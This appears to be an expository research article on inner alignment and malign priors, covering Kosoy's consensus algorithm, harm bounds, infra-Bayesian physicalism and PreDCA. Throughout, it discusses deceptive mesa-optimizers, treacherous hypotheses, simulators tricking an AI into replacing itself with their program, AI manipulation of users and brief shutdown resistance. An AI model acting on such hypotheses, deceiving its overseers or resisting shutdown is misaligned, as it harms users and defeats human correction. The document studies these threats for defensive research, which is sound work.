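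### How many questions?

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (Cohen, 2021) presented this result as a limit on what a mesa-optimizer could accomplish. In the discussion that followed, Christiano argued that the number of questions might be hopelessly large for any method of this kind. His example has N hypotheses about a person, one of them true, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the false hypotheses imply that the same catastrophic action is best. On each of the others, a single false hypothesis implies that the right action would be catastrophic, and all the rest are correct.

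The learner can't tell a false warning from a true one, so it has to ask every time. If the hypotheses start with equal weight, the number of questions is one over the true hypothesis's prior weight. Christiano thought that for a real person this weight is probably below 2^(−10^14).

Cohen accepted the example but thought it far-fetched. If the first thing the learner observes is a paragraph of text, at least half of the hypotheses that outweigh the truth will probably have predicted something else. Early observations would eliminate false hypotheses very quickly, until only deliberately deceptive ones remained. Cohen also expected many of these to make their false predictions at the same few important moments, so one question would refute many at once. Christiano replied that a competent deceiver would avoid any moment when the learner was almost sure to ask.

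Kosoy then sketched a cheaper scheme. In its simplest form there are two possible actions, 0 and 1, and every hypothesis makes definite predictions. It rests on four safety assumptions:

- The true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, a known number, so the learner can discard everything lighter.
- All malign hypotheses together weigh at most ε, also a known number.
- A learner that used only non-malign hypotheses from this prior would be safe.
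- Asking the person never makes safe behaviour unsafe.

On each round, the learner adds up the weight p₀ of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 and the weight p₁ of those that predict 1. It outputs 0 if p₀ exceeds p₁ by more than ε, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts 1. It follows the same rule for 1, and otherwise it asks a person. A lead of more than ε is safe because removing every malign hypothesis wouldn't change which prediction leads.

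While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, the learner asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer eliminates about half of the weight. After roughly log(1/ε) questions, the surviving weight is down to about ε. From then on, each question removes at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more, which can happen only about ε/δ times. The total is on the order of

log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

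If malign hypotheses have a thousandth of the weight and the true one has a millionth, this comes to about a thousand questions, compared with a million in Christiano's example. Christiano agreed that the scheme solves the problem for people who behave deterministically. For people whose behaviour is partly random, he expected the number of questions to grow as (ε/δ)².

### Can anyone show that malign hypotheses are rare?

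The scheme is a clear improvement, but it is useful only if ε/δ is fairly small. Christiano thought there was a significant probability that this ratio is 2^100 or more, which would require at least 10^30 questions. He argued that if the hypotheses are a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising if an honest one needed a hundred more bits than a deceptive one.

Cohen guessed that an honest model would be shorter than a deceptive one, since a deceptive model has to work out the truth and also decide when to lie. Christiano answered that part of a program can take longer to write out than the whole program, because a short program can generate a much longer one and then run it.

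Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, considers a more general form of the same hope and finds no known way to show that mesa-optimizers are more complex than benign hypotheses. If we could show this, we could avoid the inner alignment problem by choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. A mesa-optimizer needs goals and an ability to plan, but any good model of a world with people in it already describes goals and planning. Adding a short piece of code may also be enough to make any hypothesis treacherous. Penalizing slow programs doesn't clearly help either, because a treacherous program can spread a long calculation over its whole running time.

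This is a serious problem for Kosoy's second assumption, because nobody can then calculate ε from simplicity alone, but it doesn't show that ε/δ is large. Adding code to the true hypothesis makes it longer, so each treacherous copy has less weight than the original. The more worrying case is a malign hypothesis shorter than the true one, as a simulated universe might be.

Demski also lists several practical problems with what he calls the consensus algorithm, which acts only when a set of leading hypotheses agree:

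- Running a hundred hypotheses takes a hundred times as much computing power as running one.
- With deep learning, one would have to train many networks and hope that at least one is safe, but networks trained in the same way will probably fail in the same way.
- One of the leading hypotheses has to be at least as accurate as its malign rivals at all times. Even on a very conservative estimate, finding an exact model of a person could mean considering 10^100 hypotheses.
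- There is no useful limit on how long the system takes to settle on the truth, so it can't stay in a safe training environment until it no longer needs help.
- Malign hypotheses can still choose when the system asks for help, simply by disagreeing.

Demski considers the last of these the deal-breaker. A malign hypothesis could make a self-driving car stop to ask a question just as it needed to swerve. More generally, asking always affects the world somehow, and an optimizer could wait for a moment when the effect would be disastrous. This contradicts Kosoy's fourth assumption, which she had said people should question.

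In her reply to Demski, Kosoy said she wouldn't put such a system in a car and would use it only to help design a second, better AI. She accepts a trade-off between safety and capability, and thinks some version of the consensus algorithm can control hidden optimizers if the prior is good enough. Keeping the system away from urgent decisions answers the example of the car, but it doesn't rule out harm from a question asked at a research laboratory, where a hidden optimizer might still have some opportunities, though fewer.

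### Limiting harm directly

Kosoy has also proposed conditions that compare what happens with an AI to what would happen without it. One reason is that a regret bound guarantees nothing if the user's beliefs are too complex for any of the AI's hypotheses to capture. An AI might then be able to cause a catastrophe but unable to recognize that it shouldn't.

The dangerousness bound starts from a baseline policy that is fairly safe, such as leaving decisions to the user. Choose any event S that the AI could observe. One policy follows the baseline until S happens, and another follows the AI's learning algorithm until S happens. Both then switch to the policy that is best by the user's own lights. The AI's S-dangerousness is

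EU(baseline until S) − EU(learning algorithm until S).

The bound requires this to be low for every S. Without the switch at S, an AI could leave the present unharmed while destroying opportunities that a better AI might use later.

If an AI resists shutdown by doing the user irreversible harm, its dangerousness is high because the loss is permanent. Blocking the shutdown for a long time also makes its dangerousness high, because the losses add up. An AI with low dangerousness could therefore resist only briefly and harmlessly. Kosoy hoped this would even let people use algorithms that nobody fully understands, provided that the algorithms supply a proof of safety with each action and people can trust the program that checks the proofs. She was less sure that an AI could meet the bound if it had to rely on debate to learn what the user thinks, because it could never be certain that another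 argument wouldn't change the user's mind.

Kosoy later proposed the Hippocratic principle: an AI shouldn't make things worse, in expectation and by the user's own beliefs, than if the user had handled them alone. Let υ be a possible universe, drawn from the AI's prior ζ, and let τ be the event at which one measures the outcome. Write U(υ, τ) for the expected value of the outcome to the user if the user acts alone, and A(υ, τ) for its expected value if the AI acts. For every τ, the principle requires

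E over υ ~ ζ of max(0, U(υ, τ) − A(υ, τ)) ≤ c,

where c is a small number. The maximum with zero prevents gains in one universe from making up for harm in another. If an AI gains the user 10 points in one universe and costs 4 in another, and the two are equally likely, the average result is a gain of 3. The formula still counts a harm of 2.

An AI that always lets the user act meets the condition but is no help. In Kosoy's example of a useful AI, the user repeatedly reports how likely they are to succeed or fail at a task, and by when. The AI considers what the user might plausibly do over a short period and picks from the options that lead to the best reports. This limits how much it can gain by manipulating the user. If there is a 1% chance that the user would do something that corrupts the reports, an AI that picks the best of five samples of the user's behaviour has at most about a 5%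 chance of doing it. After each short period, the AI gets a new report and starts again.

A commenter worried that such an AI could improve things only by steps that people recognize as good, whereas chess programs often win with moves that people think are bad. Kosoy agreed that the AI wouldn't perform as well as one without the constraint, but thought it might perform well enough.

The Hippocratic principle makes harm a quantity that one can limit directly. But like a limit on Bayesian regret, the limit on harm applies to an average over the AI's prior, so it gives little protection if the real universe has very little weight in that prior.

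## Which prior would keep malign hypotheses out

According to the malign-prior argument, the Solomonoff prior may give the real world too little weight. Xu puts this down partly to the strangeness of that prior, and thinks the attack may never matter in practice because the prior is so hard to compute. In her review of Xu's post, Kosoy argues that the attack threatens any AI with these features:

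- It prefers simple explanations.
- It is Cartesian, which here means that its hypotheses describe the world in terms of its own actions and observations.
- It can work out which simple universes contain intelligent life and what the inhabitants tend to want. Kosoy, in *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, calls this hypothetical field of study "metacosmology".

She illustrates this with a story. Seven wizards summon an enormously intelligent being, the Holy One, to save their world. It soon understands the local physics and could easily do what they ask, but it can't explain why it is the Holy One and not a milkmaid. Then it realizes that many simple universes contain civilizations with a motive to simulate the Holy One in particular. A simulation would explain who it is, so it decides to serve the simulators instead of the wizards.

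Any powerful agent needs a preference for simple explanations, and a defence that relies on the AI being bad at metacosmology will fail once the AI gets better at it. Kosoy concludes that a robust defence probably has to stop the AI from being Cartesian. She has also suggested using metacosmology to design an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses, but thinks this might be very difficult.

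### Bridge rules

The laws of physics describe things like particles and fields, but they don't specify what one particular camera will record. A Cartesian agent's hypotheses therefore need a bridge rule, which says where in the universe the agent's observations come from and how to translate the physics into, say, pixels. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel suggest that the bridge rule probably takes more bits to describe than the laws themselves.

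Simulators can offer a cheaper one by writing their output somewhere easy to describe, such as their own universe's equivalent of electron spins. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Ordinary world | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of the universe | 400 bits | 450 bits |
| Bridge rule | 500 bits | 350 bits |
| Total | 900 bits | 800 bits |

The simulation hypothesis needs more complicated laws but is still 100 bits shorter, so its prior weight is 2^100 (about 10^30) times as large. Observations can't reduce this ratio while both hypotheses make the same predictions.

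In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview with Filan, Kosoy described how simulators might use such a lead. They arrange the simulation so that something wonderful happens if the AI replaces itself with a program of their choice, and something horrible happens if it doesn't. The AI then makes the replacement in the real world. Nothing wonderful follows, which refutes the simulation hypothesis, but by then the new program is already running.

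Kosoy and Appel argue that learning time can grow much faster than description length. A bridge rule may therefore slow a learner down considerably, even though it adds only a few hundred bits, which is very little data. For example, an agent guessing a password by trial and error may need about 10^n tries for n digits, so each extra digit adds only 3.3 bits to the description but multiplies the time by ten. They also point out that data eliminate bad predictors quickly but may take a long time to separate two good ones. The second point is stronger here because a malign hypothesis predicts well by design.

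The problem also arises without simulations. Suppose someone throws a towel over the AI's camera, turning every pixel black. The hypothesis that a constant of nature doubles whenever this happens is only slightly longer than ordinary physics plus a bridge rule, because "every pixel is black" is a simple event from the AI's point of view. A physicist would find the hypothesis absurd, because that event is extremely complicated to describe in terms of particles.

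A commenter on Kosoy's review thought the Holy One's reasoning was unlike a human's, and said no argument about other universes would motivate them to stab their own family. Kosoy replied that such an argument might, if they were highly confident that stabbing their family would send everyone to heaven and refusing would send everyone to hell. The commenter preferred an AI that stops and asks for help whenever its motives conflict. Kosoy answered that an AI that stops for every tiny conflict will never do anything, and that one that tolerates some doubt will side with the malign hypotheses, because they are overwhelmingly more likely from a Cartesian viewpoint. Christiano raised the same difficulty about the number of questions.

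The commenter also asked whether Kosoy would believe the attackers' story if she studied metacosmology and, if not, why an equally smart AI would. Kosoy answered that the story is convincing only from certain positions. The Holy One has reason to think that someone is simulating it, but a milkmaid can doubt that anyone would bother to simulate her. An AI and its user may see the same evidence and reach different conclusions just because the AI is a better target.

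### Removing the special viewpoint

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy has since renamed Formal Computational Realism, is her and Appel's attempt to avoid using bridge rules. A hypothesis describes the universe from the outside and gives no special place to the agent. The agent knows its own source code, looks for places in the described universe where that code is running, and expects to see the inputs the code receives there. If the code runs nowhere, the agent can more or less ignore the hypothesis.

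This requires a general test for whether a universe runs a given program. Kosoy and Appel call theirs the bridge transform. Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, explains it using 7 × 9. The explanation starts with a list of "computational universes", each of which assigns an answer to every computation. In one of them 7 × 9 is 63, and in others it is 16 or 42. The test removes every entry that conflicts with the physical facts. If somebody has worked out 7 × 9 on a calculator, all the remaining entries give 63, and the computation counts as running. If the remaining entries give different answers, nothing in the physical universe depends on the answer, so the computation isn't running.

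Γ is the set of computational universes and Φ is the set of possible physical states. A hypothesis is a joint belief about Γ and Φ. The bridge transform adds to these a subset α of Γ, which contains the universes that survive. Kosoy says this works only with infra-Bayesian hypotheses, because with ordinary probability distributions the transform implies that more or less every program is always running.

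Every hypothesis uses the same transform, so none needs its own bridge rule. Without the bridge-rule row, the ordinary world in the invented example takes 400 bits and the simulation takes 450, so the ordinary world gets about 10^15 times as much prior weight. Physicalism thus removes the advantage that simulations got from the bridge rule, but a simulation could still get more weight than the ordinary world if the simulators' universe had simpler laws than ours.

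Kosoy thinks some Cartesian agents might discover physicalism on their own. One of their hypotheses could be a physicalist agent whose goal is to be a successful hypothesis. She warns that this may be "out of the frying pan and into the fire", because the new hypothesis is another agent with the wrong goal. It would be safer to build the AI as a physicalist from the start.

The commenter doubted that programmers will have such fine control over an AI's hypotheses, since people's own bridge rules, if they have any, seem to come from a complicated mix of learning and experience. Kosoy replied that programmers have control because they write code that works for some hypotheses and not for others. That is true of an algorithm designed for a known class of hypotheses, but it doesn't help much with a neural network whose prior nobody can describe.

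### PreDCA

In the theory, one can also ask whether a running program is an agent and, if so, what its utility function is. PreDCA uses both tests to filter the prior. For each hypothesis, the AI does the following:

1. It finds its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing.
2. It classifies them. People are benign, while animals and earlier AIs are irrelevant. Anything that is clearly none of these is malign.
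3. It discards the hypothesis if any precursor is malign.
4. Otherwise, it works out what the human precursors value and combines their utility functions.

The AI then acts on the combined values from all the hypotheses that remain.

If an AI is built in a laboratory, its engineers are precursors because they could have cancelled the project, and so are their parents. If the laboratory is inside a simulation, the simulators are precursors too, since they could have chosen not to run it. They can therefore be identified however accurate their simulation is. Agents that the AI creates later don't count, so it can't make its task easier by creating new "humans" with convenient values. If it alters the people who already exist, it still has to serve the values they had before.

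The definition of a precursor has a technical problem when a hypothesis makes it certain that the engineers built the AI. Supposing that they didn't contradicts the hypothesis and leaves no basis for reasoning about what would follow. Kosoy solves this by considering that supposition within slightly vaguer versions of the hypothesis, which leave the engineers' decision open.

PreDCA doesn't require malign hypotheses to be rare, which is a major advantage over the consensus algorithm. But if they aren't rare, the classifier has to be extraordinarily accurate. Suppose malign hypotheses have 2^100 times the weight of the true one, and the classifier misses a billionth of that weight. The malign hypotheses that remain still have about 2^70 times the weight of the true one. PreDCA therefore needs physicalism to remove much of the malign weight before the classifier is applied.

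### The agreement conjecture

Kosoy later suggested that PreDCA might be safe without a filter for malign hypotheses. Her reason is a conjecture modelled on Aumann's agreement theorem, which shows that two people who start with the same prior can't go on disagreeing once they know each other's conclusions. She conjectures that two physicalist agents will reach compatible beliefs if:

- they live in the same physical universe;
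- each can see what the other sees;
- neither has a privileged place in that universe;
- they start with similar or compatible priors;
- they have similar utility functions (Kosoy isn't sure that this is necessary).

The idea is that anyone who wants to fool the AI for long must simulate what it sees, including its user. The simulation then runs the user's mind too, so a physicalist user, like the AI, would have to take seriously the possibility of being in it. The fact that the AI is a better target than its user no longer gives it a reason to believe something the user shouldn't.

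If the conjecture is true, any hidden optimizer would have to be part of a hypothesis that correctly identifies the user and that the user ought to believe too. This would prevent the AI's prior from leading it to conclusions that the user's own beliefs, properly thought through, would not support. If the evidence favoured a simulation hypothesis, the AI would still believe it, but so would the user.

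Kosoy admits that the condition about utility functions could make the argument circular. The AI is supposed to end up with the user's values because it agrees with the user about the world, but the theorem might apply only if they already share the same values. She hopes the circularity can be resolved favourably, as in some results about programs that cooperate after proving things about each other, but says it might also make the theorem "a useless tautology".

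In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she restated the conjecture without this condition, saying that two physicalist agents in the same universe, with similar priors and mostly the same evidence, should reach similar conclusions. The conjecture was still informal in 2023, and her later list of new results since that article did not include a proof. She also noted that it may be wrong to model the user as a physicalist. The user's prior may also differ from the AI's. If there were no traps, enough experience would make up for a moderate difference, but in the real world the difference might lead to an irreversible mistake.

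### From PreDCA to superimitation

By 2023, Kosoy had renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation. A superimitator takes another agent's policy and pursues that agent's goals much more effectively. In each hypothesis, the AI finds all the agents and looks for the user among them. It discards hypotheses with no user or more than one, infers the user's utility function in the rest, and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility.

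The AI recognizes the user by cause and effect. For example, if it is first switched on in a room with one person, who reads everything on its terminal while its camera films them, the actions of each quickly affect what the other sees. No other agent is so tightly connected to the AI early in its history.

Inferring what the user wants is harder, because any behaviour fits a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour. Kosoy's measure of agency penalizes such contrived explanations by favouring goals that the behaviour serves well and that are much simpler to describe than the behaviour itself. Even so, the AI may be able to infer the user's goal perfectly only if the user already acts perfectly, which would leave nothing to improve. The AI therefore needs some advantage over the user, such as a faster computer.

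The protocol has since become Computational Superimitation. Kosoy hopes to build a superintelligence based on it or on a later version, after much more theoretical work and tests on scaled-down models. She says she would stop waiting for stronger evidence only if others were about to build an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause. She would support a global moratorium that also applied to her.

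### Can a filter catch every attack?

Soto doubted that any human-made procedure could remove every kind of attack. Kosoy again compared the problem to cryptography and said she hopes to turn her informal arguments into a theorem that the system resists all these attacks.

The comparison with cryptography shows that a large number of attacks isn't a decisive objection. But cryptographers start with an exact definition of breaking a protocol, whereas PreDCA only roughly specifies what makes a precursor malign. An agreement theorem would be closer to a cryptographic proof, because it wouldn't need a list of malign agents.

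Soto also suggested that simulators could slow the exchange between the AI and its user by making tiny changes that the AI can't detect, until the AI picked someone else as the user. Kosoy answered that a slight delay would still leave the user within the limit the designers set. She worried more about a simulation that models the user too crudely for the user to count as an agent. The AI might then have to accept crude copies as possible users, unless a copy good enough to fool the AI must be an agent with similar values.

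Kosoy herself lists weaknesses in PreDCA. The definition of a precursor may contain a major conceptual mistake. She had no concrete plan for building the classifier, which needs knowledge from outside computer science. Once the AI is confident that it has identified the right people, it will defer to them only as far as their inferred values require, so they may not be able to correct it if it has inferred those values wrongly. She suggests that good tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning would reduce this danger.

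John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, questioned whether malign hypotheses are an inner alignment problem. In a comment on Demski's prospectus, he imagines a Dr Nefarious who wants to manipulate an AI through its predictions of him. The AI must either predict him correctly, which lets him control the prediction and use it, or make a wrong prediction. Wentworth argues that we don't know what we want the AI to do here, so the fault is in how we specified its task. He counts the prior and the training data as part of that task, along with the objective. If we specified all three correctly, the best possible solution would be safe, and the only inner alignment problem left would be an imperfect search for it.

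Demski replied that a problem can belong to both categories. He agreed that the prior has to be right, but thought that malign hypotheses differ from other faults in a prior. One can usually judge a prior by its average error, but here the danger comes from rare, catastrophic errors, and understanding those requires thinking about agents inside the prior. The disagreement is mostly about labels, but Wentworth's point shows that even a perfect search would not protect against a bad prior, which is also why Kosoy works on the prior.

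### Values that a physicalist couldn't have

The original version of physicalism had a strange restriction, the monotonicity principle, under which an agent could want good computations to run but couldn't want bad ones not to. The bridge transform always left open the possibility that extra programs were running, even all of them. Since an infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case, an agent that wanted to prevent some computation would have to assume that it was running whatever the agent did.

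People do have such preferences. Most, for example, would object to a detailed simulation of someone being tortured. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called this conflict the strongest objection to the theory and said every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange.

The restriction also makes a physicalist prior risky in protocols that reward an AI for its own experiences instead of teaching it a person's values. If several copies of such an agent were running, it would care only about the best-off copy. It could satisfy itself completely by running one copy in a simulated paradise, whatever happened to everyone else.

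For superimitation, Kosoy considered keeping the AI physicalist and translating the user's values into a form it could use. The AI would then ignore any wish the user had to prevent certain computations from running. She thought this might make little difference in practice, because the AI would have no strong reason to run them.

Her other idea, which she described as very early-stage, was a "transcartesian" agent, which gives the special viewpoint to its user instead of itself. This would suit a user whose values and beliefs are Cartesian, and it would avoid the monotonicity principle. But a person about to switch on a superintelligence is also an attractive target for simulators, so the AI might share the user's beliefs faithfully and be fooled along with them.

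Ogren's article presents a different solution, with mathematics by Kosoy. A new "conservative" bridge transform drops the possibilities in which more programs run than the physical facts require. A hypothesis can now imply that a program isn't running, so an agent can try to prevent it from running. A selfish agent can also care about all its copies, which removes the danger of the single copy in paradise. However, a reward for the agent's own experiences may still poorly represent what people want.

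A drawback of the new transform is that making a hypothesis more precise sometimes adds possibilities about which programs are running, which never happened with the old one. Ogren considers the monotonicity problem solved and names the lack of a learning theory as the biggest remaining gap. In 2025, researchers still had no regret bounds for physicalist agents and had not settled on a definition of regret for them.
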